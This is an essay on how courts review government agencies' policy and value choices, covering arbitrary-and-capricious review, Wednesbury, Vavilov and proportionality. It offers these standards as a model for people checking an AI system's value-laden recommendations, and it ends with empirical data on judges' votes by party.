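# Judicial Review of Agency Decisions as a Model for Overseeing AI Value Judgments

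## What do courts check when they review an agency's decision?

People who oversee AI systems have to decide whether to act on the systems' recommendations. Sometimes they can check the answer, for example by running a program to see whether it crashes. They cannot check a value tradeoff this way, because it is a choice between goods that nobody can have all at once and that reasonable people weigh differently. Suppose a health department can pay for either a dialysis unit in the city or three rural clinics, and an AI system recommends the clinics. The official who must approve or reject that recommendation could work through the question herself and compare conclusions, but then she has done all the work she wanted the system to save her, and if the two conclusions differ, she still does not know which is better. If she skips the work, her approval may mean very little.

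Courts face a similar problem when they review decisions by government agencies, the bodies to which a legislature delegates power to make rules or decide cases. People who object to an agency's decision can ask a court to set it aside. The judges usually know less about car safety or air pollution than the agency's staff, and they also have no set of correct answers to check the decision against. For policy choices, American courts have settled on what can be called reason-giving review. They check the agency's stated reasons, the factors it considered and the procedure it followed, but leave the choice itself to the agency.

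### Delegation and restraint

A legislature cannot settle every technical standard in advance. Instead, it passes a statute, the agency's mandate, that sets a goal and lists what the agency must or must not consider. The agency fills in the rest. In the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act of 1966, for example, Congress told the Secretary of Transportation to issue car safety standards that were practicable and objective and that met the need for safety. The Secretary also had to consider the available safety data and whether each standard was reasonable for the type of vehicle. Congress did not specify how much money a given gain in safety would justify.

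A court could in principle decide the whole question afresh, which lawyers call de novo review. American judges do this only for the limits of the agency's legal authority. Bolinder (2026) insists that judges must first find the statutory grant of power and define its breadth, and only then look at the agency's reasoning. The Supreme Court strengthened that first step in 2024, in *Loper Bright*, when it stopped deferring to agencies' readings of unclear statutes. But Wildermuth (2026), in *The Brave New World of Administrative Law*, expects little change for the many decisions in which Congress plainly left the details to an agency.

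The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, the general statute on how federal agencies make decisions, requires courts to set aside agency action that is "arbitrary, capricious, an abuse of discretion". Open Casebook's *Review of Agency Determinations of Policy* gives the example of an aviation regulator that must choose which of several safety technologies to require in aircraft. The regulator's power to choose is not in doubt, but it must still give the court reasons for preferring one technology to another.

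Judges hold back from remaking such choices partly because Congress gave the job of making them to the agency, and partly because the agency knows more. Both reasons apply to technical questions, but the second may be weaker for questions of value. Engineers know more than judges about crash tests, but it is less obvious that they know more about how much expense or annoyance a saved life is worth.

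### The passive-restraint case

The leading statement of what courts check comes from *Motor Vehicle Mfrs. Ass'n of U.S., Inc. v. State Farm* (1983), a Supreme Court case about airbags. Justice White's opinion for the Court begins with a regulatory history of about 60 official notices.

In 1967 the Department of Transportation required seatbelts in all new cars, under a rule called Standard 208. Too few people wore them, so the department turned to passive restraints, which protect occupants without any action on their part. These were airbags and automatic belts fixed to the car door. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which writes these rules for the department, estimated in 1977 that passive restraints could prevent about 12,000 deaths and over 100,000 serious injuries a year. One secretary suspended the requirement in 1976 because he expected public resistance.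 His successor brought it back within months, requiring manufacturers to install either device, at their choice, in all new cars by model year 1984.

In 1981, with a new president in office and the car industry in difficulty, NHTSA rescinded the rule. Its explanation was plausible. The agency had expected airbags in 60% of new cars and automatic belts in 40%, but manufacturers now planned automatic belts for about 99%, and owners could detach most of these belts once and leave them detached. NHTSA concluded that it could not reliably predict a rise in belt use of even five percentage points. Compliance would cost about $1 billion, and the agency feared that an expensive and useless rule would turn the public against safety regulation generally. State Farm, an insurance company, and an association of insurers challenged the rescission.

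White first limited the Court's own role: judges were not to substitute their judgment for the agency's. But the agency had to examine the relevant data and show a "rational connection between the facts found and the choice made". He then listed four faults, any of which would normally make a rule arbitrary and capricious:

- The agency relied on factors that Congress did not intend it to consider.
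- It entirely failed to consider an important aspect of the problem.
- Its explanation runs counter to the evidence it had.
- The decision is so implausible that neither a difference of view nor expertise could account for it.

A judge can check for the first three without forming a view on whether cars should have airbags. Deciding whether a decision is implausible comes closer to judging the outcome itself, though White's wording allows any result on which informed people might honestly disagree.

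All nine justices found the rescission arbitrary because NHTSA never discussed an airbag requirement in its statement. If detachable belts would not work, the obvious response was to disallow them and require airbags, which NHTSA still described as effective. White did not require agencies to discuss every conceivable alternative, but airbags were one of the two devices the existing rule already permitted, and NHTSA itself had judged them effective and worth the cost in 1977.

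The Court split five to four on the belts. Surveys had found that drivers of cars with automatic belts wore them more than twice as often as drivers with manual ones: 84% against 34% in the Volkswagen Rabbit. NHTSA gave these figures little weight because the buyers were not typical and the automatic belts had come with an ignition interlock, which stops a car from starting while the belt is undone. White accepted this, since he thought judges should be most hesitant to intrude on questions such as how far a field study generalises. But he objected that the agency had not considered inertia. A manual belt needs buckling on every trip, whereas an automatic belt, once reattached, keeps working until someone detaches it. NHTSA's own studies had found that inertia was a large part of why people went unbelted, so it would favour the automatic belt. Between 20% and 50% of motorists already wore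 belts some of the time, and many of them might leave an automatic one attached. White wrote that whether they would was for the agency to decide, but that it had to apply its expertise to the question.

He found a similar gap in NHTSA's reasoning about automatic belts that could not be detached. The agency had rejected them along with the unpopular interlock, without explaining why the public would resent a belt that did not keep the car from starting. White also reminded the agency that Congress had meant safety to be the most important factor, which limited NHTSA's freedom in weighing safety against cost.

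An agency may rescind a rule because the rule's benefits are in serious doubt, even with no direct evidence on the point, if it explains how it got from the available facts to its conclusion. Reciting "substantial uncertainty" is not enough. *The Future of the Duty to Engage in Reasoned Decision-Making* (Pierce, 2026) describes NHTSA as having acted on a finding inconsistent with the evidence. White put it more mildly, saying that the Court did not overturn the agency's view of the facts and that the record gave the decision only limited support.

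Justice William Rehnquist, writing for the four justices who dissented on detachable belts, thought the agency's explanation was adequate, though "by no means a model". NHTSA had expected some increase in belt use but judged it too small to justify the cost. He added that voters had just elected a president of a different party, and that a new administration may weigh costs and benefits according to its own philosophy within the limits Congress has set. Both sides agreed that an agency must explain its decision, but they differed over how complete the explanation has to be. A judge who wants a fuller explanation can find gaps in almost any decision.

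### Only the reasons the agency gave

Once the case was in court, the car makers' lawyers offered reasons against an airbags-only rule, including the difficulty of fitting airbags in small cars. White refused to consider them because they were after-the-fact rationalisations, meaning justifications made up after the decision that played no part in producing it. Courts judge an agency's decision only on the reasons the agency gave at the time.

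That rule goes back to the U.S. Supreme Court's *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Chenery Corporation* (1943). The managers of a utility holding company had bought its preferred shares while the Commission, the federal regulator of securities markets, was considering their plans to reorganise the company. Under the final plan, those shares would have become more than 10% of the new company's common stock. The Commission found no fraud or concealment, but it made the managers surrender the shares at cost plus 4% interest because it said established court decisions forbade people in their position to trade. The justices read the same decisions and found no such prohibition. By then the Commission's lawyers had a better argument, based on its long experience with how managers can manipulate reorganisations. But the Commission had not relied on that experience when it made the order, so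 the Court sent the case back.

An appeal court upholds a lower court's judgment that is right for the wrong reason, because it would be wasteful to send the case back just to get the same result. Legislation can also survive on grounds that Congress never stated, as *The Constitutional Foundations of Chenery* points out. In *Chenery*, the justices treated agencies differently because a judge who supplies an agency's missing reason is making a policy judgment that Congress entrusted to the agency alone. They compared that judgment to a question of fact that only a jury may answer, which an appeal court cannot answer in the jury's place.

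In 1935, eight years before *Chenery*, the Court was willing to supply reasons that an agency had not given. Wildermuth recounts a challenge that year to Oregon's standards for fruit and vegetable containers, in which the regulators had given no specific reasons and the justices thought of some themselves, such as better preservation of tender berries. After *Chenery*, a federal agency could no longer count on the courts to do this.

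The Commission reconsidered and reached the same result. It now explained that managers who control a reorganisation can influence both the share price and the terms. It did not question these managers' good faith, but it thought it practically impossible to prove that purchases of this kind had caused no unfairness or harm. In 1947 the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the order. It called the Commission's conclusion a "value judgment" of the type Congress had meant the Commission to make, and said that the wisdom of the principle was not the Court's concern.

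Dissenting justices criticized both decisions. In 1943 Justice Hugo Black pointed out that the managers had paid about $328,000 for stock with a book value of about $1.16 million in the new company, and he thought the Commission's grounds were perfectly clear. The Court could make the Commission "use more words", he wrote, but he could not see what the words would add. In 1947 Justice Robert Jackson complained that review had become a "hopeless formality" if the Commission could reissue the same order with a new rationale and have it upheld. He also mocked the majority for deferring to the Commission's accumulated experience with a problem it had never met before. That criticism weakens the argument from expertise but not the argument from delegation, because Congress had given the question to the Commission regardless of its experience.

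### The record and the comments

Judges check the agency's reasons against the record, meaning the materials the agency had and used when it decided, and they normally look at nothing else. This rule stops an agency from defending a weak decision with evidence it found later. It also means an agency can lose if its record is thin. In a tax case that FindLaw reproduces, the Internal Revenue Service had concluded that a woman's application could not have helped its investigation for 2013 to 2017, but its record contained little about those years. The appeals court held the decision arbitrary and capricious because nothing in the record supported the service's reason.

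Part of the record comes from the agency's critics. To make a rule under the Administrative Procedure Act, an agency publishes a proposal, takes comments from anyone interested, and issues the final rule with a concise statement of its basis and purpose. Courts have added further duties. According to Pierce, the agency must disclose the data it relies on, and its final statement must respond adequately to well-supported criticism. This greatly helps reviewers who are not experts. A judge might never notice that an agency has overlooked something, but the companies and states that will bear the cost have a strong incentive to point it out, and the judge can then check whether the agency responded.

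In *Ohio v. EPA* (2024), the Supreme Court stopped a rule because the agency had not adequately answered an objection to it (Hickman, Pierce and Walker, 2026, *Summer 2026 Update*). The Environmental Protection Agency had proposed to reject 23 states' own plans for controlling air pollution and impose a single federal plan on all of them. Commenters objected that the agency's assessment of cost-effectiveness assumed all 23 would take part, and that it would need a new assessment if some dropped out. Two appeal courts then suspended the agency's rejection of some of the states' plans, which made it more likely that the federal plan would not cover all 23. The agency adopted the federal plan anyway, adding a clause that would keep it in force for whichever states remained. Five justices held that the clause showed that the agency had seen the problem, but did not explain why the problem did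 not matter. Justice Amy Coney Barrett, writing for the other four, replied that nobody had shown that the emissions limits would have differed for a smaller group of states, since the agency appeared to have derived them from nationwide industry data. The majority answered that the government had not made that argument. If Barrett was right, the agency could have supplied the missing explanation without changing any of the limits.

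An agency that reverses itself must also acknowledge the change and give reasons for it, a duty the Supreme Court applied unanimously in a 2025 case on flavoured e-cigarettes. But these duties have a weaker legal basis than their long use suggests. Pierce wants the courts to keep them but concedes that they are hard to find in the text of the 1946 Act, and warns that a Court committed to reading statutes literally could cut them back.

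### Sending the decision back

A court that finds one of these faults usually sends the decision back to the agency (a remand), names the defect and leaves the outcome open. In the seatbelt case, Rehnquist agreed that the agency had to explain itself about airbags, but noted that NHTSA could keep the rescission if it found a rational explanation. Instead, according to a later Justice Department brief, the Secretary of Transportation adopted a rule that required passive restraints in all new cars, with a four-year phase-in from September 1986. The securities regulator in *Chenery*, by contrast, had reached the same result again after its remand, with better reasoning.

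When a court reviews a policy choice in this way, it checks whether:

- the agency had legal authority to act, which the court decides for itself;
- the agency considered the factors its mandate requires and relied on none that Congress ruled out;
- its explanation deals with the important aspects of the problem, including obvious alternatives and well-supported objections;
- the evidence in the record fits the explanation, and the conclusion follows intelligibly from both;
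- the reasons are the agency's own, from the time of the decision;
- the agency followed the required procedure and explained any change of course.

It leaves to the agency:

- the weight of each permitted factor, where Congress has not fixed it;
- the reading of evidence that experts could reasonably read in more than one way;
- the choice among defensible options, including one the judges think unwise;
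- the new decision after a remand, which may be the same as the old one.

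## How do courts review a value choice without making it themselves?

Judges can review an agency's reasons more or less strictly. A stricter judge catches more bad decisions, but one who is strict enough ends up making the choice herself. English, American and Canadian courts stop short of that at different points, so one court may reject a decision that another would uphold.

Suppose the health department that can pay for either a dialysis unit in the city or three rural clinics has no AI system to advise it this time. Its mandate is to improve health across the region, and it must consider medical need, cost and distance from care. Its staff estimate that the dialysis unit would save ten lives a year and the clinics six, but that the clinics would also serve 9,000 people who have no doctor nearby. An association of kidney patients proposes a smaller dialysis unit and two clinics as a compromise.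 The department's board reads all of this and votes for the three clinics. The minutes record the vote but no reasons, and the patients go to court.

### Weight as a matter for the decision-maker

English judges have traditionally applied the least demanding test. In 1947 a cinema company challenged the town of Wednesbury, which had allowed it to open on Sundays only if it kept out children under 15. Lord Greene, in the Court of Appeal, declined to say whether this was a good rule. He held that a court could intervene if the town had considered something irrelevant or ignored something it had to consider. Otherwise, the court could intervene only if the decision was so unreasonable that no reasonable authority could have made it, such as dismissing a teacher because she has red hair. Lawyers call this standard Wednesbury unreasonableness.

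The House of Lords applied it to a contested tradeoff in *Tesco Stores* (1995), a planning case whose judgment Stafford Borough Council reproduces. Rival developers wanted to build a superstore in Witney, a congested town, and only one could have permission. Tesco offered £6.6 million for a new link road. The Secretary of State thought a store would add little traffic and that the road had only a tenuous connection with that traffic, and he chose Tesco's rival. Tesco complained that he had disregarded its offer.

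Lord Hoffmann separated relevance from weight. The court decides whether a consideration is relevant, because that is a question of law, but how much it should count is a matter of planning judgment. Short of irrationality, the authority may give it as much weight as it likes "or no weight at all". The Secretary of State had considered the offer and found that it was not enough to change the outcome, so Tesco lost. Hoffmann recognized that this involved a real choice between values. The Secretary of State's policy was fair to developers who would not match a lavish offer, but it might not get the most for Witney. He thought the policy was defensible, but that it could also be rational to pick whichever proposal brought the public more.

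The rival developer's lawyers had proposed a stricter rule, under which an authority could count such an offer only if the development would be unacceptable without it. Hoffmann rejected this because a judge could not apply the rule without first deciding whether the development was acceptable, which was the planning question itself. American courts make local authorities show that a developer's contribution is proportionate to the need the development creates. English courts do not, and Hoffmann conceded that this meant accepting some lack of transparency in return for less judicial interference in planning.

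Judges can let their own values in even under this standard. Hoffmann recounted a 1964 case in which a council near Shoreham let a company build a concrete plant only if it built a road along its frontage and opened the road to traffic from neighbouring land. One of the judges called this an admirable way to avoid congestion, but the court held the condition unreasonable because the council could have bought the land and built the road itself. Hoffmann thought the judges had assumed that taxpayers should pay for roads, rather than the businesses that add to the traffic. Councils responded by getting the same contributions through private agreements, which nobody could appeal.

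The health board would probably win in England. It had information on need, cost and distance, and it could give more weight to 9,000 people's access to a doctor than to about four more lives a year. English law imposes no general duty to give reasons, though many statutes do. A court might therefore accept even the bare minutes, in which case the patients would never learn how the board had weighed their lives.

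### A zone of reasonableness

An American court would send the bare minutes back because it judges a decision on the reasons the agency gave at the time. Suppose the board then issues a two-page statement that sets out both estimates of lives saved and explains that the board gives more weight to reaching people who have no doctor. The Supreme Court has supported both a lenient and a strict version of arbitrary-and-capricious review, and whether two pages are enough depends on which version the court applies.

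The clearest example of the lenient version is *Baltimore Gas*, decided in 1983, two and a half weeks before the seatbelt case. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission had to consider the environmental effects of the power plants it licensed, and it assumed that permanently stored nuclear waste would release nothing. An appeals court found this assumption arbitrary. The Supreme Court reversed, and Justice Sandra Day O'Connor wrote that the Commission was making predictions "at the frontiers of science", where judges should be most deferential. She also noted that the Commission had acknowledged the uncertainty and made cautious assumptions elsewhere in the same estimates. The Court therefore let the Commission decide how optimistic to be about a risk nobody could measure, which is partly a question of values.

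In *FCC v. Prometheus Radio Project* (2021), the Supreme Court unanimously upheld an agency decision based on incomplete evidence. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates broadcasting, wanted to relax three limits on how many newspapers and stations one company may own in a local market. The Regulatory Review's *Returning to Agency Deference in Communications Law* (2021) recounts how the same two appeals judges had blocked its efforts on three of four occasions because they found too little in the record about the effect on ownership by women and minorities. The FCC had considered that effect and thought harm unlikely, though Middle Tennessee State University's encyclopedia entry on the case notes that the agency admitted its data had gaps. The Court did not require it to commission a study to fill them. Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote that a decision must be "reasonable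 and reasonably explained", and that a court only makes sure the agency has stayed within a "zone of reasonableness".

Kavanaugh went further in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025). The Surface Transportation Board had approved an 88-mile railway to carry crude oil out of Utah's Uinta Basin after concluding that the economic benefits outweighed the environmental harm. The National Environmental Policy Act requires an agency to study such harm but not to choose the greener option. An appeals court thought the Board should have looked harder at the extra drilling at one end of the line and the extra refining at the other. All eight justices who took part disagreed, according to SCOTUSblog's *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County, Colorado*, though Justice Sonia Sotomayor wrote a separate opinion, which two others joined. Kavanaugh's majority opinion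 held that courts owe agencies "substantial deference" on the scope and detail of such studies.

Lawyers disagree about how new this deference is. Columbia Law School's *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition* (2025) left open whether the Court had clarified the old standard, modified it or announced a new one. Glicksman (2025), in the subtitle of *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*, describes sweeping deference as suddenly a "bedrock principle". The law firm Pillsbury reads the ruling as still letting courts confirm that the agency considered the relevant environmental consequences and the feasible alternatives. The deference matters more here than in *Tesco Stores*, where the court itself decided what was relevant. An agency that chooses how far to look can leave out an awkward consequence and so avoid explaining how much weight it deserved.

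The board's two pages would probably pass under these cases. A lenient judge might notice that they omit the patients' compromise, but would add that an agency need not discuss every option someone can think of.

### Changing course

Suppose the previous board had chosen the dialysis unit, and the new members reversed the decision on the same evidence, only because they care more about remote villages. The Supreme Court reviewed this kind of reversal in *FCC v. Fox Television Stations* (2009). The FCC polices broadcast indecency, and for years it had overlooked isolated swear words. In 2004 it announced that a single one could break the rules, and it then applied this view to two awards shows on which celebrities had sworn. An appeals court ruled that the FCC had not adequately explained the change.

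Justice Antonin Scalia, for a majority of five, held that an agency changing its policy must show that it knows it is changing course, have good reasons for the new policy, and believe it to be better. The new policy must also be lawful, but the agency need not convince a court that it is better than the old one. Scalia asked for a fuller explanation only when the new policy rests on facts that contradict the agency's earlier findings or when people have come to rely heavily on the old policy. The FCC had no study showing that a passing swear word harms children, and Scalia did not expect one. He reasoned that nobody could run the experiment and that everyone knows children copy what they hear. Justice Stephen Breyer, dissenting, wanted the agency to explain why it had changed its mind, not just defend the new policy.

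Scalia's rule suits value choices. Two boards may weigh ten lives against 9,000 patients differently, and neither can prove the other wrong. If a new board had to show that its view was better, the first board's choice would always stand. Under Scalia's rule, the new board can return to the clinics by admitting the change and defending its priorities. But if it now claims that the clinics would save twelve lives, it has to explain what was wrong with the estimate of six. If the city hospital has already hired dialysis nurses, the board has to address that too.

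### The hard look

Other American judges read the explanation much more closely. In this approach, called hard-look review, a judge follows the agency's argument step by step and expects answers to the main objections. The Federalist Society's *Arbitrary and Capricious Review at the Court* traces it to opinions by Judge Harold Leventhal of the federal appeals court in Washington in the late 1960s and early 1970s, and to a 1971 Supreme Court case about a highway through a Memphis park. The 1983 seatbelt case made it famous.

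The health board would probably lose before such a judge because it ignored a compromise that the patients had proposed in writing. It could keep its decision if it explained why it rejected the compromise. For example, a small dialysis unit might need almost as many staff as a large one, so the compromise would leave money for only one clinic. If the board gives that reason and its evidence supports it, even a strict judge should let the clinics go ahead.

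Hard-look review can also favour one outcome. In 2010 the Securities and Exchange Commission required companies to tell shareholders about board candidates nominated by other shareholders, and to let them vote for those candidates. The Commission described the rule's advantages and disadvantages at length, but the Washington appeals court struck the rule down the next year, in *Business Roundtable v. SEC*, partly because the Commission had not tried hard enough to quantify them. Gersen and Vermeule (2016), in *Thin Rationality Review*, object that quantified cost-benefit analysis is only one way of deciding, and a disputed one. Its critics complain that it measures unlike things on a single scale and neglects whatever can't be counted. In the board's case, lives saved are easy to count, but the security of having a doctor nearby is much harder to quantify. A judge who insisted on numbers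 would therefore favour the dialysis unit, perhaps without noticing.

### Reasons owed to the people affected

Canadian courts consider whom a decision affects and whether the agency has answered their arguments. The leading case is *Canada (Minister of Citizenship and Immigration) v. Vavilov* (2019). Alexander Vavilov was born in Toronto to two Russian spies living under false names. Canada gives citizenship to almost everyone born there, except the children of diplomats and other employees of foreign governments. An official decided that this exception covered the children of spies and cancelled his citizenship. Vavilov's main argument was that the exception applied only to the children of people with diplomatic immunity. The Supreme Court of Canada found that the official had no good answer to this argument and restored his citizenship.

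The majority used the case to restate the whole standard, which Canadian lawyers call reasonableness. A judge starts from the agency's reasons, rather than first working out her own answer and measuring the decision against it. She looks for two kinds of flaw. The first is a flaw in the internal logic, such as circular reasoning or a conclusion that does not follow from the analysis. The second is a decision that the agency cannot justify given the law and facts that constrain it, including the statute, the evidence, the agency's past practice, the parties' central arguments and the effect on the people concerned. If a decision threatens someone's life, liberty, dignity or livelihood, the reasons must reflect those stakes. The judge still may not reweigh the evidence.

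A Canadian judge might therefore reject the health board's decision even after the board had dealt with the compromise. The board could cite staffing costs to explain why the patients' proposal would not work, but it would also have to tell people who may die without dialysis why it had accepted that risk on their behalf. Once it had done so, the decision could stand. *Reasonableness as Responsiveness in Administrative Law*, which compares the United States, Britain and Canada, recommends that courts in general give more weight to whether the decision-maker responded to the interests of those directly affected.

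This demand helps a reviewer who knows little about dialysis, because she can compare the patients' letters with the board's reply. An obvious weakness is that a practised writer can sound responsive without changing anything.

### Judges who do the weighing

Up to this point the board has been able to cure every fault by explaining itself better. Under the proportionality test, that may no longer be enough. Courts in Europe, Canada and elsewhere use the test when a decision limits a protected right. British judges divide it into four steps:

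1. Is the aim important enough to justify limiting the right?
2. Does the measure help to achieve the aim?
3. Could a less intrusive measure have achieved it about as well?
4. Does the measure's contribution to the aim outweigh the harm to the people whose right it limits?

Step two depends mostly on evidence. Step three takes some judgment, because the alternative will rarely work quite as well as the original. At step four, the court has to compare the two goods itself.

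A dispute about the British armed forces shows how much the result can depend on the standard of review. Until 2000 the forces dismissed anyone they found to be gay, and in 1995 four former members challenged the policy. The Ministry of Defence argued that the presence of gay members would damage morale. The English Court of Appeal applied the Wednesbury standard, somewhat more strictly than usual because of the importance of the rights, and upheld the policy because the judges could not call it irrational. All four then went to the European Court of Human Rights, which held in 1999 that their dismissals violated the right to private life. The European judges required convincing and weighty reasons for such an intrusion, and found that the ministry had relied mainly on the prejudices of other soldiers. They also criticised the English standard, writing that its threshold was so high that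 the domestic courts had effectively never considered whether the policy met a pressing need.

Suppose the health board's country has a constitutional right to life-sustaining treatment. Helping remote villages is an important aim, and the clinics would achieve it. But a judge might decide at step three that two clinics would do nearly as much good as three, or at step four that better access does not justify four deaths a year. The board could therefore lose even if it explained its reasoning perfectly. Judges usually soften the test by allowing public bodies some latitude, especially over how to spend money. The more latitude they allow, the closer they come to asking only whether the choice was reasonable.

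In correctness review, the court works out its own answer and substitutes it for the agency's. If it did this for the board's whole decision, the outcome would depend on how much the judge cared about remote villages. Courts therefore keep correctness review mostly for questions of law, and American courts now apply it to all of those, following the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024). That decision ended the forty-year-old *Chevron* rule, under which judges accepted an agency's reading of an unclear statute if it was permissible, even when they would have read the statute differently. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that an unclear statute still has a best reading and that finding it is a judge's job. In Canada, under *Vavilov*, courts uphold an agency's reading of its own statute if it is reasonable. Canadian judges are therefore more deferential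 about law than American ones, though they may expect agencies to give fuller reasons.

Roberts left room for value choices. When the best reading of a statute is that Congress gave the agency discretion, the court sets the boundaries of that discretion and, within them, checks only for reasoned decision-making. But those boundaries can settle much of the choice. The Clean Air Act allowed the Environmental Protection Agency to regulate certain power-plant emissions if it found this "appropriate and necessary". The agency made that finding first and planned to consider cost later. In *Michigan v. EPA* (2015), the Supreme Court held that the agency had to consider cost from the start, though it could decide how to do so and did not have to put a dollar value on every effect. The Court thus required the agency to consider cost but let it decide how much weight to give it, much as Hoffmann would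 have done. Gersen and Vermeule, writing while *Chevron* was still law, thought that an agency should decide which factors are relevant whenever its statute is unclear. After *Loper Bright*, they would need to show that Congress had given the agency that decision.

In the board's case, a judge would decide for herself whether "medical need" includes a healthy villager's wish to have a doctor nearby. If she decided it did not, the case for the clinics would be weaker even before anyone weighed it against other considerations.

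### Value choices that look like science

Judges defer most readily to technical expertise, which gives agencies a motive to make their value choices look technical. Wendy Wagner, a law professor, made this argument in *The Science Charade in Toxic Risk Regulation* (1995). An agency that sets a limit for a toxic chemical usually has data on how high doses affect animals, but needs to know how low doses affect people. Science can narrow the range of plausible answers but often cannot choose between them. Someone then has to decide how cautious to be and how much a small reduction in risk is worth to those who will pay for it. Wagner argued that agencies routinely present the final number as the product of science alone. This protects them in court and spares politicians an argument about values.

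The health board could do the same. Instead of stating that it prefers remote villages, it could publish a "regional access score" in which the clinics get 74 points and the dialysis unit 61. The formula would still contain the preference, but a judge who regards health statistics as the board's speciality might never look at it. Under *Baltimore Gas*, this behaviour is rewarded, because an agency gets the most deference when it describes its choice as a prediction. A hard look can encourage it too, because, as Gersen and Vermeule point out, agencies will invent a factual reason if courts insist on one where the facts do not settle the question.

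Agencies can also hide a choice behind the law. In 2017 the Trump administration ended Deferred Action for Childhood Arrivals, a policy that protected from deportation many people who had come to the United States as children. The administration claimed that the policy was illegal, so it had no choice. In 2020 five justices set the decision aside. Eidelson (2021), in *Reasoned Explanation and Political Accountability in the Roberts Court*, calls the administration's explanation buck-passing. On his reading, Chief Justice Roberts would have let the administration end the policy, but only if it admitted that it was choosing to, so that voters could hold it responsible. Eidelson, who had worked as a lawyer for some of the challengers, acknowledges that this case and a 2019 ruling on the census may prove a false start. The Federalist Society's commentary says the two cases probably didn't begin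 a trend, since the Court returned to a lenient approach in *Prometheus* within a year. It suggests that the justices may simply have been harder on President Trump's immigration policies than on other decisions.

### Political reasons

One remedy would be to let agencies be open about their political reasons. Courts have mostly expected technical or statutory reasons, and in the seatbelt case the majority ignored Rehnquist's remark that a new president had been elected. Watts (2009) argues in *Proposing a Place for Politics in Arbitrary and Capricious Review* that this leads agencies to hide their real reasons. Her example is the Food and Drug Administration's attempt to regulate teenage smoking in the 1990s. President Bill Clinton directed the effort and announced the rule himself at the White House, but the agency's official explanation barely mentioned him and relied on science and the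 statute.

Watts would let an agency count political influence among its reasons if the influence expresses a policy or a public value and the agency discloses it in the record. A health department could rescind a rule by citing the president's stated position on abortion, but not to reward groups that had endorsed him during the campaign. She admits that these two kinds of influence are hard to tell apart. She expects disclosure to separate science from politics more cleanly and to show voters whom to blame. She would start with a narrow class of decisions, such as an agency's refusal to start work on a rule that someone has requested.

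*The Irrelevance of Politics for Arbitrary and Capricious Review* (Seidenfeld, 2012) is the main reply to Watts. Seidenfeld agrees that politics may legitimately move an agency, but he thinks Watts confuses motives with justifications. Courts review the justification, which should set out what the decision will do and what people will have to give up for it. "The president wanted this" contains none of that information. If an agency could rely on such a sentence, it would have less need to reveal the tradeoff, and voters would know less. Seidenfeld also doubts that unelected judges can tell good political influence from bad. He disputes the tobacco story as well, because David Kessler, who ran the FDA, said the work was already under way when Clinton approved it.

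If the governor had promised clinics to rural voters, Watts would let the health board cite that promise in court and have it count somewhat in the board's favor. Seidenfeld would not object to the promise, but he would still require the board to state in writing that the clinics will save four fewer lives a year. His position seems stronger for a reviewer who has no view about the right balance. Knowing who asked for a decision helps her judge whether someone had the authority to make it, but she needs to know the tradeoff to understand what the choice involves.

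### The case for thin review

Gersen and Vermeule think lawyers misunderstand American practice. They counted 64 cases since the Supreme Court's 1982 term in which the justices ruled on whether an agency had acted arbitrarily. Agencies lost five and won 92% of the time. The rate is still about 88% after adding three cases that agencies lost partly for other reasons. Gersen and Vermeule regard the seatbelt case as an outlier that is popular with law professors, and they think lawyers should cite *Baltimore Gas* instead.

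Gersen and Vermeule also believe that the Court is right to be lenient, because there are limits to what an agency can know. The Secretary of the Interior once had to decide whether a desert lizard was a threatened species when nobody had a reliable count of the lizards. The evidence did not show whether the population was viable, so a court that demanded a factual reason could have struck down either answer. But the Secretary had a good reason to decide, since the law required a decision, and Gersen and Vermeule think this should suffice. They call such choices rationally arbitrary. Similarly, an agency may stop searching once it has found a policy that is good enough, just as a mushroom picker has to stop exploring the forest at some point and start picking.

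They add that experts often know things they cannot put into words, at least for a judge without their training. Under thin review an agency must still have some reason, even if only that it had to choose and could not learn more. Few decisions fail this test, but some do. In *Judulang v. Holder* (2011), the Supreme Court rejected a policy that made some immigrants' chance of avoiding deportation depend on a comparison between two lists in the immigration statute. The comparison had nothing to do with whether they deserved to stay.

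The 92% win rate does not show how strict the Court is, because agencies that expect a hard look prepare better explanations and then win more often. The government's lawyers also choose which defeats to take to the Supreme Court, and may take only the strong cases. Gersen and Vermeule raise both problems, but reply that in a survey of studies of the lower courts, agencies won about 70% of the time whatever standard the judges said they were applying. This suggests that the wording of the standard matters less than lawyers think. Their count also ends before three prominent defeats for the government: the census case of 2019, the immigration case of 2020 and *Ohio v. EPA* in 2024.

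Those who favour a harder look have a stronger case on questions of value. The lizard case was hard because a fact was missing, and no explanation could have supplied it. The health board already knows roughly what each option would achieve, and it prefers one of them. The point about expertise doesn't help the board much either. An engineer may be unable to say why a weld looks wrong to her, but a board that prefers clinics to dialysis can say so in a sentence, along with who will be worse off. Under thin review, it could leave that sentence out and say that both options were good enough and it had to pick one. Seidenfeld wants strict review mainly because it makes the agency put the tradeoff in writing. This places very little burden on the board, which remains free to choose the clinics.

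## Does reviewing reasons improve decisions?

The health board could write out its reasons in a few pages. Testing whether this would improve its choice between dialysis and clinics is hard, because nobody has an established right answer to compare the choice with. Researchers have mostly measured what is easier to observe: how often agencies win, how far judges agree with one another, how long a rule takes, and what an agency does after it loses. Few studies measure the quality of decisions, and most of those that do are laboratory experiments on questions with right answers.

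### Votes and parties

The four faults Justice White listed in the seatbelt case were meant to let judges review a policy without asking whether they liked it. If they do, Democratic and Republican appointees should reject about the same decisions. Miles and Sunstein (2008), in *The Real World of Arbitrariness Review*, tested this prediction in the federal appeals courts. Sunstein and Miles (2009), in *Depoliticizing Administrative Law*, restated the method and results and considered remedies.

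They collected 653 cases from 1996 to 2006 in which judges reviewed decisions by either the Environmental Protection Agency or the National Labor Relations Board, which rules on disputes between employers and unions. They labeled an agency's decision liberal if a company challenged it and conservative if an environmental group or a union did. They admitted this was crude, so they read every case and corrected the few labels that looked wrong. They sorted the judges by the party of the president who appointed them.

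| Judges appointed by | Votes to uphold liberal decisions | Votes to uphold conservative decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Democratic presidents | 72% | 55% |
| Republican presidents | 58% | 72% |

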